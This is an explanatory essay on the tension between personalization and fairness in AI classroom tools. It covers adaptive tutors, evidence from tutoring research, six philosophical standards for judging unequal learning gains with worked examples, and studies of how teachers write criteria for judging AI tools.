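# Personalization and fairness in AI classroom tools: how teachers and researchers frame the tension

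## What AI classroom tools adapt, and why that might narrow gaps

AI classroom tools are programs that set practice problems, explain material, comment on students' work or show a teacher which students need help. Many of them personalize, which means they vary the pace, difficulty, content, feedback or help a student gets based on information about that student. For example, in a hypothetical seventh-grade math class, all the students open the same program. Ines misses two of the first four questions, which are on comparing fractions, and the program moves her to a review of equivalent fractions from an earlier grade. Tom gets all four right and goes on to word problems about ratios.

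Ines may have gotten exactly the lesson she needed, or the program may have started her on a slower path that never reaches ratios. In *Practitioner Voices Summit*, Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026) found this tension between personalization and fairness in the criteria that 61 math educators wrote for judging AI tools. When is it fair to give students different things, and when is it unfair?

"Fairly" has at least two meanings here, which is part of the difficulty. Equal treatment means that every student gets the same teaching, time or material, and the program in this classroom fails that standard by design. Equity means fair results or opportunities, which may involve giving students different amounts or kinds of help. Whether the program is equitable depends a lot on how Ines's learning over the year compares with Tom's and, across many such students, on the achievement gap, which is the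 difference in average measured learning between two groups.

### Three kinds of tool

The program in Ines and Tom's class is an adaptive tutor, software that chooses a student's next task or hint from the student's earlier answers. Langreo (2024), in *Many Teachers Rely on Adaptive Learning Tech. Does It Work?*, writes that such software can adjust the difficulty of test questions, the support a student gets, and the sequence of content. The sequence matters most for fairness because it determines which topics Ines will have reached by June. The software estimates whether a student has learned a skill, which researchers call "knowledge tracing", and then applies a rule to decide how to respond. It usually picks tasks from a set that people wrote beforehand, so a school could in principle inspect everything a student might see.

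A large language model, an AI system trained on text, has no such stock and instead writes explanations, feedback or lesson material on request. Sometimes students use it directly, as with Khanmigo, the tutoring software that Khan Academy launched in 2023, but often the teacher uses it. Fortune (2025) describes a teacher at a dual-language school in Dallas who used ChatGPT to create a project in which students design their own soccer field with rulers and protractors, and who has it translate everything into Spanish. Because the model writes new text each time, two students who hand in similar essays can get comments that differ in length, tone or rigor, and nobody has a list of the variants to check.

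Dashboards adapt how teachers divide their attention among students. They gather data from other software and show who is stuck and who has finished. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a digital-rights group, calls the software behind them "learner profiling & management systems". An adaptive tutor can give two students hints at the same moment, but a teacher who spends six minutes with a student the dashboard flagged has six fewer minutes for everyone else.

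Actual products mix these, and they also differ in how much a human does. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) summarizes a Stanford research brief that describes a range. At one end, a human tutor does everything. In between, an AI tool assists the tutor behind the scenes, or the student works with the AI while a tutor watches and steps in. At the other end, the student works with the AI alone. People who say "AI tutor" often mean only this last arrangement.

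### How many teachers and students use AI

About six in ten American teachers use AI for their work, and the share has stopped rising. Gallup most recently found that 59% of K-12 educators used it in the 2025–26 school year, compared with roughly 60% of teachers the year before (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). In separate surveys, the EdWeek Research Center put the share of teachers at 34% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). By November 2026, the center found that educators' use had held steady for a year (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*).

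A Center for Democracy & Technology survey found that 85% of teachers used AI in 2024–25, according to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), compared with 61% in EdWeek's survey. Some of the difference probably comes from wording, since EdWeek's figure includes teachers who use AI "a little", an amount no one has defined.

None of these surveys measures the share of students who get personalized work from an AI tool. The headline figures include teachers who use AI only to draft quizzes. Gallup's closest figure is in Malek Ash's *Three in 10 Teachers Use AI Weekly, Saving Six Weeks a Year*, which reports that about 28% of teachers used AI at least monthly in 2024–25 to modify materials to meet student needs. The surveys may also undercount adaptive tutors, because a teacher who has assigned one for years may not think of it when asked about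 AI. Riddhi Divanji, who led a study of adaptive tutors at the research organization foundry10, calls AI-enabled tools "very pervasive across classrooms in the U.S." RAND, a research institute, found that use was lower in higher-poverty schools in 2023–24.

Students use AI at least as much as their teachers. In RAND's youth panel, which covers students from middle school through college, 48% used AI for homework in May 2025 and 62% did in December, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026). Four in five high school and college students use AI for schoolwork, according to Stanford's AI Index, as reported in Constantin's *Only 6% of teachers say their school's AI policy is clear* (2026). High schoolers mostly use it to find sources, edit essays and brainstorm. Students personalize this help themselves by deciding what to ask for, and the school may never see the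 result.

Teachers are largely working out the rules for using AI on their own. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Malek Ash and Senseman) reports on a Gallup survey of 2,069 public school teachers in February and March 2026. Only 18% had any formal guidance from administrators on using AI, and 69% had no guidance, formal or informal, on using it for one-on-one instruction or tutoring.

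### What the tools adapt to

A tool needs information about a student before it can adapt to them, and the source of that information matters a good deal for fairness.

Most adaptive tutors respond to **measured performance**: right and wrong answers, hints used and time taken. This is appealing because a student gets a fractions review based on her own work. But the program records the same wrong answers whether she doesn't understand fractions, misread the English in a word problem or slept badly.

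Adapting work to students' **interests** poses relatively little risk to fairness. A geometry project about soccer fields can teach the same geometry as one about bedrooms or gardens, and if it does, a student who gets the soccer version loses nothing. Problems arise when the theme changes the math, for example if the soccer version requires only measuring but the garden version requires a proof.

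A **declared need** is one that the student, a parent or the school has reported to the teacher or the software, for example that the student has a disability or is still learning English. Translating a worksheet into Spanish is one adaptation to such a need. The case for different treatment is clearest here, because without the translation the student may not be able to do the math at all. However, the translated worksheet may not require the same thinking as the original.

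Finally, a tool can adapt to **group identity or culture**, for example by choosing stories, names or examples to suit a student's ethnic background, or by changing the tone of its feedback. Unlike with the other bases, the information is about a group. If a prompt states that a student is Black or Latina, the model adapts its response using patterns in text about many other people. The response might include an example the student recognizes, or it might set lower expectations for the student.

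Information about a student's work and background can overlap in practice. A student's essay gives a language model clues to the writer's first language, even if nobody declared it.

### Differentiation, ability groups and software pacing

Teachers varied work long before they had software for it. UCLA guidance for schools describes differentiated instruction as offering several learning experiences in response to students' varied needs, with activities that differ by difficulty or topic. A teacher who does this draws on information that isn't in a log of students' answers, and can quickly change her mind. Software applies the same rule in every classroom that uses it, which makes it more consistent than a tired teacher at the end of the day, but also means that a badly set rule misplaces students in all of those classrooms.

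In ability grouping, by contrast, a school or teacher sorts students by measured attainment into separate groups or classes, which are then taught differently. In its long-lasting form, tracking, a student stays in a low or high sequence of courses. An older review from the National Education Policy Center warns that weaker students in such systems risk "an inferior curriculum" and a low track for their whole school career. BOLD's *How to deal with students' individual differences* reports that the sorting is often biased by race or social class, and presents adaptive teaching in mixed classrooms as more promising.

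Personalization began partly as a remedy for tracking, and its advocates still present it that way. KnowledgeWorks (2021), an organization that promotes personalized, competency-based learning, calls tracking "anathema" and describes a system in which varied pacing does not lead to ability grouping.

Software pacing can defeat that aim without anyone intending it. Suppose a course has 40 skills in a fixed order, and each one opens only when the student has passed the one before. Tom passes two a week and Ines passes one, so after twenty weeks Tom has finished the course and Ines is halfway through. Suppose the teacher also has a dashboard, which shows her five students stuck on the same skill. She sensibly calls them over to work together. When she does this again the next week, she gets mostly the same five, because students who move at the same speed stay together. The class now has a low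 group that nobody planned, and that group is taught only the first half of the course.

There are real differences from old-fashioned tracking. The group has no name, and Ines can leave it on any day by passing more skills. But to catch up she has to move faster than Tom for weeks, when going slower than Tom is what put her there. A school could check for this by comparing students' places in the program in October with their places in May. (Ranks stay fairly stable under ordinary teaching too. Under ordinary teaching, though, Ines would at least have sat in on the ratio lessons. How much she would have got out of them is the part people disagree about.)

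### Bloom's two sigmas

Although pacing software can spread a class out, some people expect it to narrow gaps. Much of that hope goes back to a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Bloom claimed that one-to-one tutoring raised achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Schools could not afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged educators to find a cheaper method that worked almost as well. Builders of tutoring software have cited that challenge ever since, and Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, called his 2023 talk on Khanmigo "The Two Sigma Solution".

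Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* traces the two-sigma figure to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to whole-class teaching, tutoring, or "mastery learning" (whole-class teaching plus feedback and retesting). After three weeks, the tutored students outscored the whole-class group by about two standard deviations. The test covered only what they had just studied, either probability or cartography, which the researchers chose because the students knew nothing about them. Tutored students who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) also got corrections and a second quiz, which the whole-class group never had. The mastery-learning students, who had the extra quizzes but no tutor, scored about 1.1 standard deviations above the whole-class group. That leaves roughly 0.9 for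 the tutoring. The tutors had special training and replaced the classroom teacher.

Research on ordinary tutoring has found much smaller effects, though they are still large by the standards of education. A 1982 review of 65 studies found an average effect of 0.33 standard deviations. A 2020 review of 96 studies found 0.37, and none of those studies reached two standard deviations. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024), the largest review so far, pooled 265 randomized trials and found an average of 0.42. For large American programs evaluated with standardized tests, the effect fell to 0.21 in programs with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 in those with 1,000 or more. An effect of 0.16 moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. All of these trials involved human tutors, and Kraft and colleagues excluded software that worked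 without one.

Bloom's number and the other average effects also can't show whether tutoring narrows gaps, because that depends on who gets it and who gains most from it. Education Next points out that two sigmas is more than twice the test-score gap between children poor enough for free school lunches and children who pay full price. Suppose that gap is 0.8 standard deviations. If only the poorer children got two-sigma tutoring, they would end up 1.2 ahead. If all children got it and gained equally, the gap would still be 0.8. With the more realistic effect of 0.16, tutoring only the poorer children would reduce the gap to 0.64.

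### The argument, premise by premise

An adaptive tutor usually goes to the whole class, so the case that it narrows gaps has to rest on something other than handing it only to students who are behind. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. Students in the same class need different things next.
2. A uniform lesson therefore leaves some of them behind.
3. Software can estimate each student's need accurately, in every group of students.
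4. Students who are behind use the software enough.
5. Their learning then rises by more than that of other students.

If all of that holds, the gap shrinks. Researchers can check this with trials or usage logs, but what Ines needs next also depends on the goal. She needs the review if the goal is to be secure in fractions, but if she has to sit the same exam as Tom in June, she may need the ratio lesson now, with help on fractions as they come up. Whoever designed the sequence has already chosen a goal, and no record of her answers can show whether it is the right one.

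The claim that students need different things has decent support, some of it from a tutoring program that ignored it. Schwartz (2025), in *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?*, describes a Stanford evaluation in a large urban district, where 270 kindergartners and first graders took part in the study of an early reading program. Every child started at the same place, with very basic skills in hearing and manipulating sounds. Children who began with low scores grew somewhat compared with a control group, and children who began higher did not. Elizabeth Huffaker, the lead author, thinks that most of them never reached enough new material. A math program in the same district let tutors skip around, and there achievement rose once children got at least half the planned sessions. (The subjects and the children differed, so this is no clean test of tailoring.)

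In the reading program, though, the children who were ahead lost out. A uniform lesson set at a low level holds them back and narrows the gap, while one set at grade level holds back the children who are behind and widens it. If the program had been personalized well, the stronger readers would have gained too, and the gap might have been wider.

Teachers have doubts about how accurate the tools' estimates are. The foundry10 researchers interviewed 25 teachers, support staff and product developers, and heard that the tools' data do not always match teachers' own grading and may miss part of what a student has learned. Interviews can't show how often the estimates are wrong, or whether the errors fall more on some groups than others. The argument that these tools might narrow gaps depends in particular on accurate estimates for students who are behind.

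The argument currently looks weakest on use. The Stanford brief on AI tutoring cites a study in which 40 to 47% of students never used the AI platform when left to work independently. Adding human oversight improved engagement but not achievement, and the strongest results so far came from AI tools that human tutors used. Low use isn't limited to software. In the district with the reading program, children completed only about 30% of the recommended reading sessions and 36% of the math lessons. Developers of adaptive tools similarly told foundry10 that teachers often don't use the products enough for students to benefit. They may be right, but a tool will not narrow many gaps if it works only at a level of use most classrooms never reach.

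The remaining claim is that students who are behind gain more. Researchers call the difference between a tool's effects on two groups' learning its differential effect. Suppose Ines's group starts at 50 points on a test and Tom's at 70. If the tool adds 10 points to both, the gap stays at 20. If it adds 12 for Ines's group and 7 for Tom's, the gap narrows to 15. If those two gains are swapped, the gap widens to 25, even though both groups have learned more and, for groups of equal size, the average gain is the same as before the swap.

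One reason students who are behind might gain more is that math builds on itself. A student who missed fractions gets little from the next ten lessons, so learning fractions helps with all ten. There is a similar hint from human tutoring, where Kraft and colleagues suspect that effects shrink in bigger programs partly because those programs take in students who stand to benefit less. But the grade-level lesson was holding Tom back too, and an adaptive tutor with no upper limit lets him move ahead. If he also learns faster per hour, the same forty minutes a day will take him further than it takes Ines.

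## Six standards for judging unequal learning

If a tool helps both Ines and Tom, but helps Tom more, one teacher may call that unfair and another may call it a success, even when they agree about every test score. They disagree about the standard, meaning which facts about minutes, scores or gaps make a result fair.

The word "equity" doesn't settle which standard to use. Many teachers have seen a cartoon of three people of different heights trying to watch a ball game over a fence. In the picture usually labeled "equality", each person stands on one crate, and the shortest still can't see. In the one usually labeled "equity", the shortest has two crates, the tallest has none, and everyone can see. In *Conceptions of Equity in Education* (2022), the philosopher Harry Brighouse objects that both pictures show equality, the first of crates and the second of views. He wrote a paper with Meira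 Levinson and Tatiana Geron on how people in education use "equity", and he reports that they mean many different things by it, sometimes within a single document. The National Academies' *Equity in K-12 STEM Education* (2025) distinguishes five conceptions and urges people who make decisions about schools to be clear about which one they hold.

The sociologist Christopher Jencks set out several interpretations of equal opportunity in a 1988 essay about a teacher dividing her time, "Whom Must We Treat Equally for Educational Opportunity to be Equal?" According to Brighouse and Swift (2008), in *Educational Equality versus Educational Adequacy*, each interpretation, taken as the only principle, seems to have consequences that few people would accept. A teacher who uses software still faces this problem because she has a fixed number of minutes.

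### One class, four options

Tom is in group A and Ines is in group B. The groups are the same size, and A starts the year ahead. The teacher has 120 minutes a week for helping students, and the school can buy one of three tools or none. For now, we assume that students in the same group end the year with the same score. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | Minutes of help (A, B) | Final scores (A, B) | Gap | Sum of scores |
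|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60, 60 | 70, 50 | 20 | 120 |
| Tool X | 60, 60 | 85, 60 | 25 | 145 |
| Tool Y | 45, 75 | 72, 62 | 10 | 134 |
| Tool Z | 30, 90 | 66, 60 | 6 | 126 |

The pass mark is 60. Here are six standards that the school could use, stated as rules for this class.

| Standard | Rule | What it favors or allows |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Give both groups the same minutes of help | No tool or X |
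| Equal outcomes | Make the gap in final scores as small as possible | Z |
| Priority to the worst-off | Make the lower group's score as high as possible | Y |
| A threshold for everyone | Get every student to the pass mark | X, Y or Z |
| Greatest total learning | Make the sum of scores as large as possible | X |
| No one made worse off | Leave neither group below its score with no tool | X or Y |

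(Buying nothing also satisfies the last rule, trivially.)

### The same minutes or the same scores

Equal treatment is the easiest of the six standards to check, since a parent could measure it with a stopwatch. It also guards against favoritism. In *Equality or Priority?*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) explains that when officials hand out publicly owned goods that they could easily divide, people may rightly be suspicious of unequal shares. On this view, equal shares are the default, and departing from them requires a moral reason. A public school teacher's time is roughly this kind of good. If Tom's mother learns that his group gets 30 minutes a week and another group gets 90, she can fairly ask why.

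There is often a good reason to treat students unequally. Two students can sit through the same sixty minutes when only one of them can read the worksheet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Educational Opportunity* makes a similar point about disability, where giving students the same thing isn't always enough to treat them as equals. The encyclopedia article *Social Justice* quotes a passage in which Aristotle says that equal shares for unequal people cause quarrels. But he meant people of unequal merit, so a school that took his advice might give extra minutes to Tom for doing well instead of to Ines for falling behind.

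Equal treatment also doesn't help the school choose between tool X and no tool, although both groups score much higher with X for the same minutes. The school also has to decide what to count as equal treatment. If tool X is an adaptive tutor, it meets the standard if the school counts minutes but not if it counts material, because students are given different material.

Equal outcomes usually require unequal treatment. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Equality* (2025) compares this to medicine, where making people equally healthy means giving more care to the sick. In the example, tool Z narrows the gap to 6 points by giving group B three times as many minutes as group A.

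The case for equal outcomes is stronger for children than for adults. When adults compete on fair terms, unequal results may reflect their choices and effort. Stanford University's *An Introduction to Equality of Opportunity* suggests that equal outcomes may be appropriate for children because they have much less control over both. Ines didn't choose her parents' income or an elementary school that rushed through fractions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes another argument, about groups, to John Roemer. If talent is spread the same way in two groups and their results still differ, the groups must have faced different obstacles.

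Both arguments depend on who is in group B. The political philosopher John Rawls held that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they were born into. He called this fair equality of opportunity. If group A is richer than group B but has the same range of talent, the 20-point gap violates Rawls's principle. If group B instead consists of students who find math harder, the gap doesn't violate it. Matthew Clayton and Richard Arneson have asked why the distinction between class and talent should matter so much, since people choose neither their talents nor their parents' wealth. Teachers also can't observe native talent directly. A test score, or a tutor's estimate of what a student knows, reflects everything the student has already had the chance to learn.

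A standard of equal outcomes favors tool Z over tool Y, even though everyone learns less under Z. Group A scores 66 instead of 72 and group B scores 60 instead of 62, and the only gain is that the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. Philosophers call this "leveling down". In Parfit's more extreme example, if inequality is bad in itself, then it would be in one way good if all sighted people went blind, even though this would do nothing for people who were already blind. Many people find that impossible to believe.

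Some egalitarians accept the conclusion but deny that it does much damage to their view. Larry Temkin, whom Parfit quotes, thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because equality isn't all that matters. Brighouse and Swift also treat educational equality as one value among several, and rank it below improving the lives of the people with the worst prospects and below letting parents and children have close relationships. On this view, someone can regret a wide gap and still prefer Y to Z. That seems a good defense of caring about gaps, but it means equal outcomes can't be a complete rule for choosing a tool.

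People outside philosophy also worry about leveling down. The Education Next opinion piece *How to Unpack an Ideological Suitcase* accuses San Francisco of leveling down by keeping high-achieving students out of algebra until ninth grade. Whether that's right depends partly on whether other students learned more as a result. If they did, the policy traded one group's learning for another's, like choosing tool Z over no tool. If they didn't, it was like choosing Z over Y.

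### Priority to the group that is behind

Parfit's alternative to equality is the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike equality, it gives no weight to gaps between people. Parfit compares being worse off to being at a high altitude. People high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, Ines's trouble with fractions matters because of what she can't do, and it would matter just as much if Tom were struggling too. The Priority View gives no reason to choose Z over Y, because Z benefits nobody.

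It does give a reason to choose Y over X. Parfit starts from Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child will flourish, or to a city where the other child can get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the other child would from the city. Nagel thinks helping the second child is still more urgent, although other considerations could outweigh this.

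Versions of this standard differ in how much priority they give to people who are worse off. The table uses a strict rule, which is to raise the lower score as far as possible, however much anyone else loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains a related rule, Rawls's "difference principle", which allows departures from strict equality so long as they make the least advantaged people in a society materially better off. Rawls was writing about a whole society's institutions, not seventh-grade math scores. Parfit's version is looser than the table's, because a large enough benefit to better-off people can outweigh a small one to worse-off people.

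The difference matters in this class because choosing Y over X gives group B 2 more points and group A 13 fewer. On the looser version, Y is better only if a point for B counts more than 6.5 times as much as a point for A, so a teacher who counts B's points double, or even five times, should buy X. Some people who say that struggling students come first would probably hesitate to weight their gains that heavily.

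Strict priority is also hard on group A. Taken literally, it could mean spending no public money on very talented students unless this helped the students at the bottom, and many people think schools owe something to talented students in their own right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection and also objects that strict priority ignores inequality higher up, for example between a student in the middle of the class and one at the top.

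The strict rule's result also depends on what "worst off" means. If it means having the lowest math scores, the rule favors Y. But people care about scores largely because of the lives students go on to lead, and group A's learning could affect group B's lives. In an earlier post on the blog Crooked Timber, *Educational Equity and Educational Equality* (2009), Brighouse argues that priority gives us a powerful reason to develop the talents of people who might create wealth and technology that help, for example, the severely cognitively disabled. Freiman's *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education* goes further, arguing that letting parents spend unequally on their own children's schooling serves the poor better than forbidding it, all else equal.

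Brighouse and Swift accept that this could be true in some societies. If taxes direct most new wealth to the poorest third, and officials see their job as public service, then Tom's extra 13 points may well benefit Ines. They doubt it is true where the gains go mostly to a small group of high earners. Such people can make things worse for everyone else, as when wealthy Londoners buy second homes in rural Wales and local children can no longer afford to live there. Economists would have to work out which kind of society a school is in. A school can't do that while choosing math software, so if it wants to put the worst-off first, it will probably have to use scores as a rough guide.

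### Enough for everyone

The threshold standard, which philosophers and lawyers call "adequacy", is popular in the United States partly because of the courts. In 1973 the Supreme Court found no federal right to education and allowed unequal school funding based on local property taxes. Campaigners then turned to state courts, where, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have had more success arguing for adequate schooling than for equal schooling. *Fair Opportunity in Education* (Anderson, 2007) describes the result as a shift from equal inputs for rich and poor children to educating every student to at least an adequate level.

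The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Debra Satz think adequacy is the right standard, not just the winnable one. They think schooling should enable people to deal with one another as equals in public life. Those who will hold power need to understand the people whose lives they affect, and everyone else should be able to face the powerful without deference. Once everyone has that much education, they see no injustice in some students having more. The threshold needn't be low, and Anderson sets it at enough education to complete a serious four-year college degree.

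The standard also fits a common view of a teacher's job. Michael Walzer writes that a reading teacher's job is to teach children to read, not merely to offer them the opportunity to learn. In the example, using no tool leaves group B at 50 and so fails Ines, however fairly the teacher divided her minutes.

Brighouse and Swift object to adequacy with an example. Suppose every child is already above the threshold and the school system receives a windfall. Adequacy gives no reason to spend it on the children with the worst prospects instead of on a gifted program that helps richer children into elite universities. Brighouse and Swift think fairness gives at least some reason to favor the children with the worst prospects, even if other considerations outweigh it. The four options raise the same problem, because tools X, Y and Z all get everyone to 60, and the threshold can't help a school choose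 between a 25-point gap and a 6-point gap.

The school's choice also depends heavily on the pass mark. At 61, only Y would get everyone to pass, and at 63 no tool would. A tool that raised group B from 50 to 59 would achieve nothing by this standard, though Ines would have learned a good deal. The example also understates the problem, since half the students in a real group that averages 60 may score below 60. And some students with severe cognitive disabilities can't reach a given threshold however much help they get, so a school that cared only about the threshold would have no reason to teach them.

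Defenders of adequacy can answer part of this objection by letting the threshold move. How much someone needs to know to serve on a jury, or to have a decent chance at college, depends on what other people know. If group A reaches 85, perhaps 60 is no longer enough. Weishart (2014) concludes that equality and adequacy depend on each other and that children are owed an education that is "adequately equal and equally adequate". A moving threshold makes the adequacy standard more plausible, but a school that adopts it has to keep track of the gap between groups after setting a pass mark.

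### The most learning

Utilitarians want the greatest total benefit, so a school that applied this standard to scores would buy tool X. On this view, every student's learning counts equally. If the school buys Y instead, group B gains 2 points and group A loses 13, and it isn't obvious what justifies that loss. Even Anderson, who holds a different standard, calls the development of human talents a great intrinsic good, both for the person who has them and for others.

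The sum makes sense only if a point is worth the same anywhere on the scale. Parfit explicitly assumes this about his imaginary units of benefit, but it may not be true of test points. Going from 50 to 60 might mean that Ines finally understands fractions, while going from 75 to 85 might mean that Tom makes fewer careless mistakes. If so, a utilitarian who counted real benefits instead of points might prefer Y.

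But suppose the points really are equal, and another version of tool X takes group A to 100 and group B to 46. The total is 146, one more than before, so a school that cared only about total learning would have to switch. Most people would want some rule against that, because group B would score 4 points lower than with no tool and 14 points below the pass mark.

### Worse off than what?

The sixth standard is that no one should be made worse off. Economists call a change that helps someone and harms nobody a Pareto improvement. The standard is appealing because nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. Karumbaiah, Yin and Brighouse report in *What Constitutes AI Harms and/or Unfairness?* (2026) that teachers mostly saw little unfairness when some students benefited and none lost.

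The standard is quite conservative, though, because a loss to the group that is ahead is enough to rule out a tool. Tool Z would raise group B's score by 10 points, from failing to passing, but the school can't buy it because group A would lose 4.

Whether a group is "worse off" depends on the comparison. Group B gains 10 points from X compared with no tool, but that is 2 points fewer than it would gain from Y. Karumbaiah and colleagues put these comparisons into separate cases for teachers to discuss. In one, a tool leaves a group with less learning than a feasible alternative would. In another, a tool leaves everyone better off than before but helps one group more. Tool X fits both descriptions. Whether Ines's parents have grounds to complain about it depends on whether the school could have bought Y, given its budget and what was on the market.

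Someone has to choose a baseline. If the rule were instead that no group may do worse than under any other feasible option, the school would have to reject every option, including using no tool. X leaves B worse off than Y does, and Y leaves A worse off than X does. Tool Z and no tool both leave everyone worse off than Y does.

Most people choose the status quo as the baseline, and it is convenient, but Brighouse and Swift call it "theoretically arbitrary". Group B's 50 may itself be the result of worse schools or less help at home. A school that measures every change from 50 treats that score as all Ines could expect. On the Priority View, a person's position is bad insofar as she is worse off than she might have been. By that measure, the right comparison for Ines is 62, and X falls short of it.

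Researchers who study classroom software can miss this loss. Suppose they compare classes that use tool X with classes that use no tool. They will find gains of 15 points for group A and 10 for group B, and can truthfully report that both groups benefited. They won't find that group B would have gained 2 more points with tool Y, because nobody in the study used it.

### When the scores decide college places

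In the example so far, Ines's learning is valuable whatever Tom's score is, because she can use fractions to cook or check a bill. But students also use what they learn to compete with each other. Crooked Timber's *More on Positional Goods* (2004) defines a positional good as one whose value to a person depends on that person's place in the distribution. A place at a selective college is the usual example. A high score is partly positional too, because how much it helps a student get in depends on everyone else's scores. Anderson describes the worry that one person's gain in achievement then reduces another's prospects.

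Suppose each group has 100 students and a college takes the 100 highest scorers out of the 200. Suppose also that scores now vary within each group, following a bell curve around the group's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. Under each of the four options, the two groups would split the places roughly as follows.

| Option | Average scores (A, B) | College places (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
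| No tool | 70, 50 | 84, 16 |
| Tool X | 85, 60 | 89, 11 |
| Tool Y | 72, 62 | 69, 31 |
| Tool Z | 66, 60 | 62, 38 |

Compared with no tool, tool X raises group B's average math score by 10 points but lowers its number of college places from 16 to 11. X's wider gap was at most a reason for regret when only learning mattered, but now it keeps five students in group B from getting into college.

Several of the standards give different answers if the school applies them to places instead of scores. The total is always 100, so the greatest-total standard no longer favors any of the tools. The standard that no one may be made worse off rules out buying any of them, because every place that one group gains is a place that the other loses. Priority to the worst-off now favors Z instead of Y, just as equal outcomes does. Cass discusses a more general argument that if a good is positional, people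 who care only about priority or about a threshold also have a reason to reduce inequality, because the gap itself harms whoever is behind.

Leveling down also looks less foolish, because group B gets 38 places under Z instead of 31 under Y, even though both groups learn less. Brighouse and Swift similarly argue in their paper on positional goods that leveling down can improve some people's absolute position.

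Kotzee (2013), in *Educational Justice, Epistemic Justice, and Leveling Down*, thinks their argument fails on its own terms and distracts from what education is worth apart from competition. The example partly supports the second complaint. Choosing Z over Y gets seven more students from group B into college, but both groups, 200 students in all, know less math on average. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a college place is worth compared with a few points of math, and people will differ about that.

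Narrowing the gap in school may also provoke a response from parents. If tool Y threatens group A's college places, parents in that group who have money can buy tutoring. Stanford University compares this to an arms race that the government can't win, since better-off families can always spend more. Philosophers who find that discouraging sometimes focus instead on the rewards of winning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lesley Jacobs argues that equal educational opportunity matters all the more when a single competition decides who gets health care, leisure and a good income. If missing a college place cost students less, or if the college had 150 places for the same 200 students, tool X's wider gap would do group B less harm.

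## How teachers judge fairness in AI tools

Teachers who evaluate AI tools tend to start from a list of things they want a tool to do, and rarely from a standard like the six above. Many want a tool both to suit each student and to be fair to all of them. In four recent studies, researchers asked a total of 218 educators about this. None of the samples represents teachers in general, so the studies are better evidence of the reasons teachers give than of how many teachers hold each view.

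### What math teachers asked for at the Stanford summit

Demszky and colleagues collected their criteria at a two-day summit at Stanford in June 2025. They chose 61 math educators from 308 applicants, looking for a mix of grade levels, experience and attitudes to AI. Fifty were classroom teachers, and the other 11 were school leaders, instructional specialists or consultants.

On the first day, small groups picked a classroom problem and tried to solve it with ChatGPT. One teacher, John, asked for a problem on systems of equations about social justice in Mexico. ChatGPT wrote one in which a worker may be earning more per hour than a colleague because he is a man. John objected that the wages were invented, and another teacher, Pamela, pointed out that most math problems are made up. In response, John specified that he wanted real data, with sources, without having to ask several times. His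 complaint applies to a lot of personalized material. The problem suited the class he had in mind, but students could have learned false figures about Mexican wages.

On the second day, the participants wrote rubrics for judging AI tools, describing low and high performance on each criterion. They had ten minutes for a first draft, which they then discussed and revised. Demszky and colleagues ended up with rubrics for 55 teachers, containing 211 criteria. They sorted the criteria into 18 types and counted how many teachers had at least one criterion of each type. Some of the counts were:

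| Type of criterion | Teachers (out of 55) |
|---|---|
| Trustworthiness and transparency | 27 |
| Accuracy | 26 |
| Accessibility | 26 |
| Adaptability | 24 |
| Cultural and community relevance | 23 |
| Productive struggle (students do the thinking) | 20 |
| Efficiency | 20 |
| Fairness and bias | 16 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Accessibility here includes support for several languages, adjustable reading levels, and a choice of formats such as text and speech. Cultural relevance means examples that fit and respect students' communities. Both usually require a tool to give different students different things.

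"Fairness and bias" covers only avoiding stereotypes and working equally well for different groups of students. A teacher who wants a worksheet read aloud so that a student with dyslexia can do the same math as everyone else presumably cares about fairness too, but her criterion would count as accessibility. So the 16 of 55 teachers counted under "fairness and bias" may not be the only ones who thought fairness mattered.

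Demszky and colleagues say that teachers wanted tailored content but also worried about bias and equal treatment, and that customization can make fairness "harder to define and verify". Fairness is harder to verify because a teacher has to check thirty versions of a worksheet for stereotypes instead of one. It is also harder to define, because she can no longer point out that everyone got the same thing and needs another way to decide which differences are acceptable.

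It's less clear that individual teachers feel this tension. Demszky and colleagues found it by looking at all the teachers' criteria together. Of the 55 teachers, 23 asked for cultural relevance and 16 asked for fairness, but they don't report how many asked for both. The number could be anywhere from zero to 16, and we would expect about seven if the two kinds of criteria were unrelated. If no teacher asked for both, the tension would be a disagreement between teachers rather than a dilemma each teacher faces, and a school would have to handle it differently.

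The sample rubrics in the appendix show that at least some teachers wanted both personalization and fairness. One teacher asked in a single line for real-world tasks that are "stereotype free, and culturally relevant". Another asked for a tool that adapts to students' interests and pace and, two lines later, for one that makes all students feel included. Neither teacher suggested that these requirements conflict, and they need not conflict in a single math problem. Demszky and colleagues have put the original criteria online. If the file keeps each teacher's criteria together, someone could quickly count how many teachers asked for both.

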